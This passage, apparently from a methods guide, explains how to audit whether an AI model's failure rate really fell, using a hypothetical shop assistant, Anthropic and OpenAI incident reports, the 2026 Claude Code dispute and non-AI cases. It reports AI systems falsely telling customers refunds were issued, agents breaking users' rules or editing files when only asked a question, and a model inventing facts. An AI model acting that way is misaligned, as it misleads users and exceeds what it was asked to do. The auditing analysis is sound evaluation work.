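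Transluce suggested this may be because the user's sessions contained explicit rules about reviewing code, and an agent can only break a rule that exists. Many coding sessions have no such rules, so they could not have contained this kind of hit, but they still count towards the denominator. If users write fewer rules from one month to the next, the failure rate per session will fall even when agents break the same proportion of the rules they are given. A better denominator would be the number of sessions in which the failure was possible. In the shop, that might mean leaving out conversations in which no customer could have expected money back. Two hits fell outside the refund requests, though, so counting only those requests would be too narrow.

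A simple check is to recalculate both rates without the user who supplied the most hits. If the improvement disappears, the evidence was more about that user's work than about the model. The auditor can also calculate a rate for each user and average the rates, but this measures something different, because a user with one session then counts as much as a user with a thousand.

Transluce also warned that differences between the models' rates were unreliable, because each model had run on a different, non-random part of the data. The same problem arises when a new version gradually replaces an old one. The people who switch first may be more experienced or have harder problems to solve, and their sessions differ from those of people still using the old version. Comparing the two versions in the same week removes any difference between months but not the difference between users.

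### Giving both models the same conversations

Transluce suggested replaying the same tasks with different agents as a remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes an attempt at this. Williams and colleagues had used the approach to predict failure rates after release. In the system card, OpenAI also uses it to compare two models on the same mix of cases.

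OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. For coding agents, it took unfinished sessions from its own staff and had both models continue from the same points. A coding agent takes actions such as changing files or contacting other systems, so OpenAI built a simulator to supply the responses those actions would have received. When another model was shown pairs of real and simulated sessions, it picked the real one only 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

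The coding comparison found GPT-5.5 slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories of misconduct, nearly all of it minor. The rate of cases at the second-highest severity level was 0.01% for both. Because both models faced the same openings, a shift in what OpenAI's staff were working on cannot explain the difference. OpenAI could then sort the flagged cases into recurring situations and trace much of the difference to them. For instance, GPT-5.5 was more likely to start making changes when the user had only asked a question.

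OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 Thinking write simulated replies to its own old ChatGPT conversations. Apart from chance, the failure rates in the simulated replies should have matched those in the originals, but some differed noticeably, so OpenAI describes its estimates as biased and the method as experimental. The safest comparison is between simulated replies from both models, because if an auditor compares the new model's simulated replies with the old model's real ones, some of the difference will come from the simulation.

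The system card also reports scores on a set of difficult prompts built around cases that OpenAI's existing models had handled badly. OpenAI cautions that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. The set can show whether a model has improved on known weaknesses, but a large gain on it could mean a tiny one for most users.

Two accurate audits can report very different improvements if one counts claims and the other counts responses. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each response.

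Replaying old conversations also misses changes in user behaviour that the new model causes. If customers learn that a shop's assistant now handles refunds properly, more of them may ask it for one, and the old transcripts won't include those extra requests.

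## Could the drop have begun before the intervention?

So far the shop's auditor has treated January to April as one period with a failure rate of 2.08%. The auditor can also use the run dates to divide this period into months.

| Month | Transcripts | Hits | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 300 | 10 | 3.33% |
| February | 300 | 9 | 3.00% |
| March | 200 | 1 | 0.50% |
| April | 160 | 0 | 0% |
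| May | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| June | 15 | 0 | 0% |

The failure rate fell from 3.2% (19/600) in January and February to 0.28% (1/360) in March and April. Almost all of the fall happened before the new system prompt took effect on 1 May.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the early fall. January and February supplied 600 of the 960 earlier transcripts, so with a constant rate they would have supplied about 62.5% of the 20 hits on average. The chance of finding at least 19 there would have been about 1 in 1,000. (The auditor picked the end of February after seeing the data, which flatters the result. But four months can be divided in only three places, so allowing for the choice raises the figure to about 3 in 1,000 at most. Formal tests for a change point, the moment at which the data suggest that the rate changed, make a similar allowance.)

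### How pooling shifts the credit

The figure of 2.08% is an average of the two earlier rates, weighted by the number of transcripts:

(600/960) × 3.17% + (360/960) × 0.28% = 2.08%

The failure rate in the 40 later transcripts is 2.08 percentage points lower than this average. But if the March and April rate of 0.28% would otherwise have continued, the new prompt could have lowered it by at most 0.28 points. The other 1.8 points, or 87% of the drop, came before the new prompt. At a rate of 0.28%, an unchanged model would produce an average of 0.11 hits in 40 transcripts, and none about 90% of the time.

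The size of the apparent effect depends mostly on how far back the auditor looks. The failure rate before the new prompt is 2.08% if the baseline starts in January, 1.52% if it starts in February, and 0.28% if it starts in March. April alone gives zero, which leaves nothing for the prompt to improve. All four figures are correct, but only the last two describe the model that the new prompt was added to.

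Pooling can even make a harmful change look good. Suppose the shop had examined 1,000 transcripts from May and June and found 10 hits, a rate of 1%. The failure rate would seem to have halved from the pooled baseline, although it would have more than tripled since March and April.

### What else could have lowered the rate?

If the fall is real and began around the start of March, the auditor should look for causes from that time. For example, the shop's supplier may have updated the model without changing its name, as Google did when it redirected requests for an older Gemini model. Such an update usually changes other behaviour too, such as the length or tone of the replies, so the auditor can check whether those changed in the same week.

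Another possible cause of an early drop is a change that nobody remembers as a fix. Perhaps the shop's engineers connected the model to the payment records in late February so that it could answer questions about orders, which also let it see whether a refund had gone through. If the auditor asks what the shop did about false refund claims, the staff may mention only the new system prompt, so it is better to ask for a list of everything that changed.

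A staged release is harder to date, because the change reaches customers in steps. Suppose the shop tried a new returns page on a fifth of its customers in mid-February, extended it gradually and announced it on 20 March. Customers who used the page would no longer ask the model for a refund, so the hits would start to fall a month before the announcement.

Customers may also have changed their habits without any help from the shop. The 960 earlier transcripts include 240 refund requests, with a failure rate of 7.5% against 0.28% for the rest. If all 240 requests had come in January and February, an unchanged model would have produced these hits on average:

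January and February: (240 × 7.5%) + (360 × 0.28%) = 19

March and April: 360 × 0.28% = 1

These numbers match the monthly table exactly. It is hard to believe that no customer asked for a refund in March or April, when 4 of the 40 did so in May and June. But if the share had already dropped to 10% by March, an unchanged model would have produced 3.6 hits in March and April on average, and one or none a little over 10% of the time. The end of the Christmas returns could therefore explain much or possibly all of the early fall. To find out, the auditor would have to count the refund requests in each month.

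### Infections in English intensive care

Health researchers met the same problem in Matching Michigan, a programme that England's National Patient Safety Agency ran from April 2009 to March 2011. It aimed to reduce bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, which are tubes inserted into a large vein to give drugs or monitor a patient. The programme tried to repeat a result from Michigan, where 103 intensive care units had cut these infections from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) with hygiene rules and changes in working culture.

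It covered 223 intensive care units, of which 215 sent in at least some data. The units joined in four successive groups. Each group had a training day on recording infections and, some months later, another on preventing them. The evaluation, published in 2013, covers 20 months, 438,887 catheter-days and 884 infections that patients acquired in intensive care.

In adult units the rate fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first quarter to 1.48 in the last, a drop of 60%. In children's units it fell from 5.65 to 2.89, but there were so few cases that this could have been chance. Infection Control Today reported that English units had cut infections by more than 60% and matched the low American rates. It quoted the programme's clinical lead, Julian Bion, who called the result very impressive.

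Bion also pointed out that no national figures existed before the programme, so nobody could look up the earlier trend. But the groups joined one after another, and their starting rates provided a substitute. Each group began recording its infections before it was trained in prevention. If the training had caused the fall, each new group should have started near the old, high rate. Instead, each started at about the level the previous group had reached after its training, which means infections had been falling in the untrained units too.

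Other results were consistent with this. The fall did not speed up after the second training day, and units that attended both days did not have lower rates than the rest. Infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care fell in parallel, although the programme did not target them. The evaluators had no denominator for those earlier infections, so they could compare only the proportions. Catheter use stayed nearly constant over the months with data, so a drop in use could not explain the result.

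The evaluators concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement. English hospitals had been through several national campaigns against infection since 2004, and bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to common antibiotics, had halved since 2008. A later study of national infection records, *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, describes the 60% fall as following both the programme's interventions and changes across the health system.

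The evaluation does not rule out an effect from the programme. Units still waiting to join could read about the recommended methods on a public website from the start, and may have worked harder to avoid falling behind. If so, the programme caused some of the improvement in the untrained units, and comparing them with the trained units would understate its effect. Units may also have reported fewer infections because they knew others would see the figures.

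### When an early fall is compatible with an effect

The waiting units are an example of anticipation, in which people respond to an intervention before it takes effect. A language model can't respond to a system prompt it hasn't yet received, but the people around it can act early. Support staff at the shop might have heard in March that management was worried about false refund claims and begun to take over those conversations. The project, though not the prompt, would then deserve some credit for the early fall in failures. If the staff went back to their other work on 1 May, the failures might return.

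Early roll-out is the other possibility. The shop may have tried the new prompt on some of its customers in March and April, in which case 1 May is only the date on which it reached the rest. A simple calculation shows whether this could account for the fall. If the old prompt gives a failure rate of 3.17% and the new one removes the failure completely, then with a share f of conversations on the new prompt the overall rate is:

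(1 − f) × 3.17%

This equals 0.28% only if f is about 91%. A trial on a tenth of the customers would have lowered the rate only to 2.85%, so the auditor would still need another explanation for most of the fall. If the trial covered nine tenths of the customers, 1 May is the wrong dividing date.

A trial would also give the auditor a better comparison than before-and-after figures do. Customers with the old prompt and customers with the new one would have used the same model in the same weeks, so a model update or the end of the Christmas returns would have affected both groups. If failures had almost vanished among customers who still had the old prompt, the new prompt could not have caused that drop.

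### The faults in Claude in August 2025

The same errors can arise when dating the start of a problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some of the company's Claude models gave worse answers that summer. From 5 August, a fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Some users complained in early August, but the company could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback.

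On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers. The change accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The misrouted share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Complaints spiked on 29 August.

An auditor who had only the complaints would probably have dated the fault to 29 August, 24 days too late. Undoing that day's change would have cut complaints sharply and seemed to solve the problem, but the original fault would have remained, still sending about 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers. A change point in the complaints can mark the day an old fault became common enough to notice.

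Even the spike may have had several causes, because two other faults had appeared on 25 and 26 August. One came from a defect in the software that prepares Claude for Google's chips, which could make the model miss the most likely next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this defect until Anthropic removed the workaround in August. A search for changes in late August would have found the removal, but the defect was much older.

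The remaining fault stopped in two models before it was fixed. A faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into computer code. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September. Sonnet 4 had the problem until that day, but the postmortem gives the affected dates for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 as 25 to 28 August and does not explain why the failures ended sooner in those models. An auditor with Opus transcripts from before and after 2 September would find all the failures in the earlier set and might credit the reversal, although the failures had ended five days before it. With daily counts for each model, the auditor could have seen that the Opus failures ended before the reversal.

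The end date of the routing fault is also unclear. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's public status page, gave 4 September as the fault's last day. According to the later postmortem, the company began releasing the fix on 4 September and finished by 16 September on its own platform and by 18 September on Amazon's. Some requests may therefore have gone to the wrong servers for up to two weeks after the date on the status page.

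### The Claude Code dispute of 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become careless. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* traced the complaint to the GitHub account of the executive, Stella Laurenzo. Programmers use GitHub to share code and report faults.

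The figures behind the complaint are in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The user name belongs to Ben Vanik, whom Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits with the data analysis for Laurenzo's report. He had Claude itself examine 6,852 saved session files covering 30 January to 1 April.

Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Claude Code used to display this text but stopped in March. In Vanik's files, the text was hidden in 1.5% of reasoning passages on 5 March, 58% on 8 March and 100% from 12 March. According to the analysis, this roll-out "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality, and a separate report of the decline appeared on 8 March.

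It also contains evidence against that date. Each reasoning passage comes with a digital signature. Where the text was visible, the signature's length closely followed the text's length (a correlation of 0.971 in 7,146 passages), so it could be used to estimate how much Claude had reasoned even when the text was hidden. The median was about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February and 560 in the first five days of March. After 12 March, when all the text was hidden, it was about 600.

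By this estimate, reasoning had shrunk by 67% before the hiding began and did not shrink further once the hiding was complete. Vanik acknowledges the earlier fall and suggests that the hiding kept users from seeing it. This claim is more modest than the headline, and the data fit it better. But the estimate assumes that the relationship between signatures and reasoning stayed the same after the text disappeared, which nobody outside Anthropic could check.

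Other measures can be compared across three periods. The last column gives the share of the change from the first period to the third that had already appeared in the second, before 8 March.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | Share of change before 8 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 83% |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | 65% |
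| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 actions | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 60% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 20% |

The middle period combines several weeks, and most of its data may come from early March. Vanik's busiest day was 7 March, with 11,721 requests to the model, compared with 1,498 recorded in all of February. But the analysis also gives weekly figures for files read per edit. The ratio was 6.3 in the week of 2 February, 5.2 the following week, 2.8 in the week of 16 February and 2.5 in the week of 2 March, so most of this decline happened in February.

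Interruptions, by contrast, rose mainly after 8 March, and something may well have become worse that month too. But interruptions depend on the user as well as the model, and Vanik was changing how he worked. In February he ran up to three sessions at once on two parts of one project. In early March he expanded to between five and ten or more sessions across ten projects. This change could have affected any of the March figures, but it came too late to explain the February ones.

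The percentages also imply that the "good" period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the other two. Vanik had lost his January logs, and the February logs may be incomplete too. The analysis counts 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model, although a prompt normally leads to at least one request. Its claim that requests rose 80-fold from February to March is therefore doubtful.

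### A zero from before the detector existed

The most widely repeated number in the dispute came from a small program that Vanik wrote to stop Claude from giving up early. Whenever Claude tried to end its turn, the program searched Claude's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" or "known limitation", and told it to carry on if it found one. The analysis reports 173 such interventions in the 17 days after 8 March and none before. TechRadar reported this as a rise from zero to around 10 a day.

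The program's log begins on 8 March. The analysis does not give the day Vanik installed it, but according to the analysis he added each phrase after a particular incident and had not needed the program during the good period. The program therefore probably did not exist for most of the time before 8 March, so it would have recorded nothing then, however the model behaved. It also could not have counted the incidents that led him to write it, because they happened first.

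Another line of the same analysis confirms that the true number was not zero. Before 8 March, Vanik had corrected Claude six times for refusing to take responsibility for a fault, which is one of the behaviours the program looks for. After that date he did so 13 times. A rise from 6 to 13 is much less dramatic than one from 0 to 173, and it too needs a denominator. (The counts of interventions do not agree with one another either. The five categories add up to 149 and the daily figures to 176.)

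If the program did run on 7 March, the fact that it flagged nothing would be strong evidence, because that was the busiest day in the files. The installation date is therefore crucial. Vanik could also have searched the saved messages from February for the same phrases, so that both periods were checked the same way. Even then, a list of phrases collected in March would probably catch more of Claude's habits from March than from February.

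### Anthropic's two explanations

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied under the user name bcherny that the hiding affected only the display, not how much Claude reasoned. Vanik's own estimate supports this, since the median hardly changed while the text disappeared. Cherny also suggested that Claude had mistaken missing text for missing reasoning when it analysed the files. That may have influenced the wording of the analysis, but it doesn't explain the February fall, which Claude measured while the text was still visible.

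Cherny offered two causes for that fall. On 9 February, with the launch of the model Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. On 3 March, it lowered the default effort to medium. He described both as February changes, but the second came too late to explain anything in late February. The first fits well. Vanik's baseline of 2,200 characters ends on 8 February, the day before the switch. The baseline may therefore come largely from an older model, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new model from that of adaptive thinking.

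Anthropic's late-April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, lists three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default effort from high to medium, a change it reversed on 7 April. It made a faulty change to idle sessions on 26 March and added an instruction to write briefly on 16 April. The list does not include adaptive thinking, although Fortune (2026) had also reported Cherny's reference to it.

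| Date in 2026 | Change | What it could explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | New model with adaptive thinking | Shorter reasoning and fewer files read in February | The further rise in interruptions in March |
| 4 March to 7 April | Medium effort by default | Worse work in March for users who kept the default | The February fall, and complaints from users on high effort |
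| 5 to 12 March | Reasoning text hidden | Why users noticed or suspected a change in early March | The February fall |
| 26 March to 10 April | Faulty removal of old reasoning | Forgetful, repetitive sessions from late March | Anything earlier |
| 16 to 20 April | Instruction to write briefly | Worse code in mid-April | Anything in Vanik's files, which end on 1 April |

The hiding began one day after the change in default effort. Even if quality had been steady until early March, nobody could have separated the effects of the two changes by date alone, and a user would naturally have blamed the visible one. Sources also differ on when the default effort changed, with Cherny giving 3 March and the postmortem 4 March. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about the complaints, the company pointed to a 6 March post by Cherny about the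 setting.

Lower effort should mean less reasoning, but Vanik's estimate of its length rose from about 560 characters in the first days of March to 600 after 12 March. This measure therefore shows no sign of the change that Anthropic lists first, perhaps because Vanik had chosen his own effort setting or because the signatures were a poor guide once the text was hidden. Other users did notice the change. One wrote below Cherny's reply that quality had plunged before they knew about the new default, and that they had not had a terrible session since raising the effort to its maximum.

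A display change can also affect results through the user. Another participant said they read the reasoning to stop Claude when it was heading the wrong way. With the text hidden, the same mistake would go further before anybody caught it. This might have made the work worse even though the model reasoned as before.

None of the changes in the postmortem explains the third row of complaints, which comes from a single user. This user had always worked on high effort and dated the decline to between 20 and 23 March, partly from messages sent to colleagues at the time. That is several days before the fault of 26 March and more than two weeks after the effort change, which should not have affected this user anyway. Cherny read five of the user's transcripts and confirmed the high setting. He found that Claude had invented facts on turns where it had not reasoned at all, and he suspected adaptive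 thinking. The user then turned adaptive thinking off but still reported similar problems.

The postmortem's evidence for the April instruction comes from tests of the system prompt rather than from dates. Dates could hardly isolate the instruction's effect, because the instruction came out on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Earlier tests, over several weeks, had found no loss.

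From 13 to 25 March, the lower effort setting was the only one of the three changes in force. From 26 March to 7 April it overlapped with the fault in idle sessions, and between 10 and 16 April none of the changes applied. An auditor who pooled everything from 4 March to 20 April would mix all these conditions. A week-by-week comparison, starting before 4 March, of users on the default setting with users who had chosen high effort would be more informative, because only the first group should have seen performance worsen on that date. Anthropic could make this comparison, since Cherny could look up the effort setting of individual sessions, but the postmortem does not include one.

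## How can chance, delay or a changed judge imitate a fix?

Suppose a company's model fails in a steady 2% of cases, and the company checks 100 cases a week. It finds two failures in an average week, but sometimes none and sometimes five or six. Its engineers rewrite the system prompt whenever the company finds five or more in a week.

At a constant 2% rate, a week has about a 5% chance of reaching five hits. The chance that this happens at least once in half a year is:

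1 − 0.949²⁶ ≈ 0.74

The engineers will therefore probably rewrite the prompt at some point even though nothing has gone wrong. The week that triggers the rewrite has 5.4 hits on average, and the next week averages two, whatever they do. Regression to the mean alone makes the failure rate appear to fall by 63%.

Comparing longer periods reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The four weeks up to and including the first bad week average 2.7 hits, so the four weeks after it will still look about 26% better, even if the new prompt is useless. Leaving out the bad week overcorrects slightly. The weeks before it all had fewer than five hits, or the engineers would have acted sooner. They therefore average only 1.8 hits, which would make a useless prompt seem slightly harmful.

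If the company has more logs from the bad week, it can draw another 100 cases from them at random. The new cases will average two hits if the rate stayed constant, but more if the behaviour really got worse that week.

The monthly figures make chance an unlikely explanation for the shop's high winter rate. But a temporary rise with a real cause, such as the Christmas returns, also ends by itself. If the shop ordered its new prompt because of the winter's failures, some improvement by May was likely even without the prompt.

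### Re-running only the prompts that failed

The same error is easy to make with test prompts. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts, each with a 10% chance of producing a failure, and about 100 fail. The developer then changes the model and re-runs those 100. Even if the change did nothing, only about 10 will fail again, so it will look as if the change fixed 90% of the failures. About 90 of the other 900 prompts would also fail on a second run, but the developer has no reason to re-run them. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies ways to predict which prompts in this second group would fail if run more often, after a few runs without a failure.

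The false improvement is smaller if some prompts fail every time. With 50 prompts that always fail and 500 that fail 10% of the time, the first run again gives about 100 failures, but about 55 of those prompts fail again on a re-run. The developer can measure the false improvement by re-running the failed prompts on the unchanged model first, because any failures that disappear then can't be due to the fix.

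### Connecticut's crackdown on speeding

Road deaths in Connecticut in the 1950s are a classic case of regression to the mean. In 1955, 324 people died in motor accidents there, a record for the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for at least 30 days. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956. Ribicoff said the programme had saved forty lives, a 12.3% reduction, and called it "definitely worthwhile".

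Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), plotted traffic deaths for every year from 1951 to 1959. The fall in 1956 was less than half the size of the rise in 1955, and smaller than the rise in 1953. It was the largest fall, but only slightly larger than those of 1952, 1954 and 1958. The record number of deaths in 1955 had probably prompted the crackdown, so deaths were likely to fall in 1956 even without it.

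Even within 1956, the apparent effect depended on the date of the count. At the end of June, deaths were 22 below the previous year's, and Ribicoff announced that the state had saved lives. By early September, the totals for the two years were 194 and 195.

Campbell and Ross then compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Deaths per 100,000 residents fell in all four in 1956, and in Rhode Island they fell by more than in Connecticut. This suggests that much of Connecticut's fall would have happened without the crackdown. In the next three years, however, Connecticut's rate kept falling while Rhode Island's rose, and the gap between Connecticut and the four states together steadily widened. Regression to the mean can explain a return to the usual level in 1956, but it doesn't plausibly explain a gap that keeps growing. (The comparison might even understate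 the effect, if the crackdown also slowed drivers in neighbouring states.)

Glass used monthly figures in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, published with their paper. The crackdown came at the end of a record year, in December 1955, which had the highest death rate per mile driven of any month since the start of 1951. January was also usually safer than December, and the fall in the death rate from December 1957 to January 1958 was almost as large as the one that followed Ribicoff's announcement.

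After removing the seasonal pattern, Glass estimated that Connecticut's rate fell by 0.152 deaths per 100 million miles, which could easily have been chance. He estimated that the rates in the other four states rose by an average of 0.256. The difference between these changes, 0.408, would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. Glass considered this reliable evidence that Connecticut's rate fell relative to the other states, but more than 60% of the difference came from the rises in those states. He also acknowledged that he had not corrected for regression to the mean and did not know how to.

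Campbell and Ross concluded that deaths had followed a sustained downward trend, with "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown was responsible.

### Failures that nobody has found yet

Recent months can also look better because people have had less time to find the failures in them. Suppose a product has 1,000 conversations a month, 20 of which contain a failure, and the company learns of the failures from complaints. An auditor counts the reported failures on 30 June.

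| Month | Actual failures | Share found by 30 June | Failures found | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 20 | 100% | 20 | 2.0% |
| April | 20 | 90% | 18 | 1.8% |
| May | 20 | 70% | 14 | 1.4% |
| June | 20 | 40% | 8 | 0.8% |

The failure rate never changed, but June looks 60% better than March, so any fix released in the spring would look successful. If the auditor counts again at the end of August, the June figure will have risen to 18 and the decline will have moved to July and August. A decline that moves with the audit date is a sign of reporting lag.

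To correct for the lag, the auditor divides by the share expected to have come to light:

estimated failures = failures found / expected share found

For June this gives 8/0.40 = 20. The auditor can get the expected shares from older months by looking up what share of the eventual complaints had arrived after one month, two months and so on. As with drug side effects, failures that nobody ever reports cancel out if they make up a constant share of all failures.

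The correction is least reliable for the latest month, which is also when the auditor needs it most. The auditor found 8 failures from June but could easily have found 5 or 11 by chance, which would have changed the estimate to 12.5 or 27.5. In the first days after a fix, when perhaps 10% of failures have come to light, each additional complaint adds 10 to the estimate. The expected share may also be out of date. If the company adds a complaint button in June and people report 60% of that month's failures by the 30th, rather than the expected 40%, the auditor will find 12 and estimate 30, a 50% rise that did not happen. If nobody has reported any failures, dividing zero by 0.40 still gives zero, so the auditor must allow for missed failures in the upper limit instead.

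The auditor could instead give every case the same search time by counting only failures found within 30 days of the run date and leaving out cases less than 30 days old. If 55% of failures are found within 30 days, each complete month will show about 11 and the series will be flat. This method needs no estimated shares, but it discards almost half the failures and all of the latest month. It can also mislead if people start reporting failures faster or more slowly.

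The lag could matter in the shop as well. A false refund claim might come to light only when a customer complains that the money never arrived. With the shares in the table, the 25 transcripts from May and 15 from June would reveal only as many failures as 23.5 transcripts with a full search:

(25 × 0.70) + (15 × 0.40) = 23.5

At the old rate of 2.08%, the auditor would expect 0.49 hits instead of 0.83. An auditor who compares each sampled transcript with the payment records avoids this problem, because they don't have to wait for complaints.

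The delay between a failure and its discovery varies widely. Retailers may wait days for click and sales figures to reveal a bad change to their product search. Anthropic's January 2026 incident came to light in August. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 public failures of AI systems and found that 53% were "silent", meaning that people learned of them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. Everyday errors that never become public may follow a different pattern, so an auditor should estimate the delay for each kind of failure from the product's own records.

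### A judge that finds fewer failures

A change of judge can make the measured failure rate drop overnight. The measured rate depends on two properties of the judge, the share of failures it detects and the share of good cases it wrongly flags:

measured rate = (true rate × share detected) + ((1 − true rate) × share wrongly flagged)

Suppose that in each of two months, 50 of 1,000 cases contain a failure. The first month's judge detects 90% of the failures and the second month's judge detects 60%. Even if neither judge raises a false alarm, the number of detected failures falls from 45 to 30, and the model seems to have improved by a third.

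False alarms can matter more when failures are rare. Suppose only 2 of 1,000 cases contain a failure. A judge that detects both but wrongly flags 2% of the other cases will flag about 22 in total. A new judge that also detects both but wrongly flags only 1% will flag about 12. The measured failure rate falls by 45%, although both judges detect every failure.

In the shop example, replacing the judge at the start of March could have contributed to the early fall. If the old judge detected 90% of false refund claims and the new one 60%, the measured rate would have dropped from 3.17% to 2.11% with no change in the model. The new judge could explain the whole fall to 0.28% only if it detected about one in eleven of the failures the old one would have caught.

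Campbell and Ross use the term "instrumentation" for a change in measurement that can look like a change in the thing measured. Recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from local police. Campbell and Ross also warn that officials often change their record-keeping along with the policy they want to evaluate. An AI team may likewise rewrite its grading instructions in the same week as its system prompt. The phrase detector in the Claude Code dispute was an extreme case, because it could not record anything until it was introduced.

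*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from the US retailer Target, which uses OpenAI's o3 model to judge whether its product recommendations are relevant. The team checked o3 against about 420 recommendations that human experts had labelled. With the original grading prompt, o3 detected 75.3% of the poor recommendations and flagged 24.1% of the whole set. With a revised prompt, it detected 58.4% and flagged 20.3%. The two runs used practically the same recommendations (two lacked a score in the second), so the 16% fall in the number flagged came from the change of prompt.

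Target adopted the revised prompt anyway, partly because its staff could not review as many alerts as the original produced. On a graph of alerts alone, the recommendations would have appeared to improve on the day of the switch. The revised prompt also worked far worse with another judge, GPT-5, whose score for telling poor recommendations from good ones fell from 0.836 to 0.528, where 0.5 is guessing.

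### Judges that change without notice

An auditor who leaves the grading prompt alone may still get a different judge, because the provider can update the model behind it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested this with Perspective API, a commercial service that researchers used to score how toxic a text was. In 2020 it had rated 21,744 prompts in a public dataset as toxic. When the team submitted the same dataset in February 2023, it rated only 11,676 as toxic, a fall of 46%. (The paper gives 49%, which does not match its own counts.)

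Scores could also shift within months. The team re-scored the old outputs of 37 language models in a public benchmark that was about six months old. The share of text rated toxic changed for 13 of the models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. A developer who compared a new model's fresh scores with an old model's published ones might have reported an improvement that came from a change in the scoring service.

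A new version of a language model used as a judge can be more lenient or stricter than the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three judges scored the same research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma judge was stricter on a specially chosen test set, but on the wider pool the difference was small enough to be chance. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, so somebody who read a few might not have noticed that the scores had become useless.

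Some updates matter less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four successive releases of the MiniMax model as judges and found no significant difference in accuracy in any of their nine comparisons between neighbouring releases. But two equally accurate judges can still report different failure rates if one misses more failures and the other raises more false alarms.

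An auditor can watch for changes in the judge with a fixed set of cases that humans have already labelled. In Li (2026), *Who Drifted*, the current judge keeps re-scoring these cases while it monitors the product. Changes to the product can't affect the cases, so if their scores move away from the human labels by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed. In tests, the method correctly identified a change of judge in all 60 runs where Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 110 of 120 runs where the grading prompt was made stricter. If the product and the judge change at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, so the auditor still has to check whether the product changed too.

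### Judging old and new cases together

If the old outputs still exist, the auditor can discard the earlier verdicts and judge everything again. The shop's auditor would put all 1,000 transcripts into one file, remove the dates, model names and system prompts, and shuffle them. The system prompts are removed because their wording would show whether a transcript came from before or after 1 May. One judge then grades every transcript using the same instructions. The auditor records the judge's exact version and the date, since a later audit may need to repeat the judging.

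Shuffling the old and new cases together protects the comparison if the judge changes during the work. A tired human may become less strict, or a provider may update a model halfway through, but both periods will still get about the same proportion of strict and lenient verdicts. Hiding the dates matters most with human judges, who may judge a doubtful reply more leniently if they know it came after a fix they hope has worked. At Target, the two experts labelled the recommendations without seeing any model's scores. They still disagreed on about 15% of the recommendations, so it would have been risky to give one expert the old cases and the other the new ones.

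If the judge compares two replies and chooses the better one, the auditor should also vary which period's reply comes first. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the replies, one of the stronger judges in their study changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Asking the same judge several times helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Taking the majority of five votes raised the weakest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

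Even an unchanged judge that can't see the dates may be less accurate in one period than in the other. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for cases where an unchanged judge stops agreeing with humans because the material has changed. A fix can cause this drift. If the shop's new prompt leads the model to write "your refund is on its way" instead of "I have issued your refund", a judge that learned to recognise the old wording may miss the new one. To check, humans can label a random sample from each period without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include cases the judge passed, because any failures it missed will be among them.

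From these labels, the auditor can estimate the judge's error rates for each period and correct the measured rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate − share wrongly flagged) / (share detected − share wrongly flagged)

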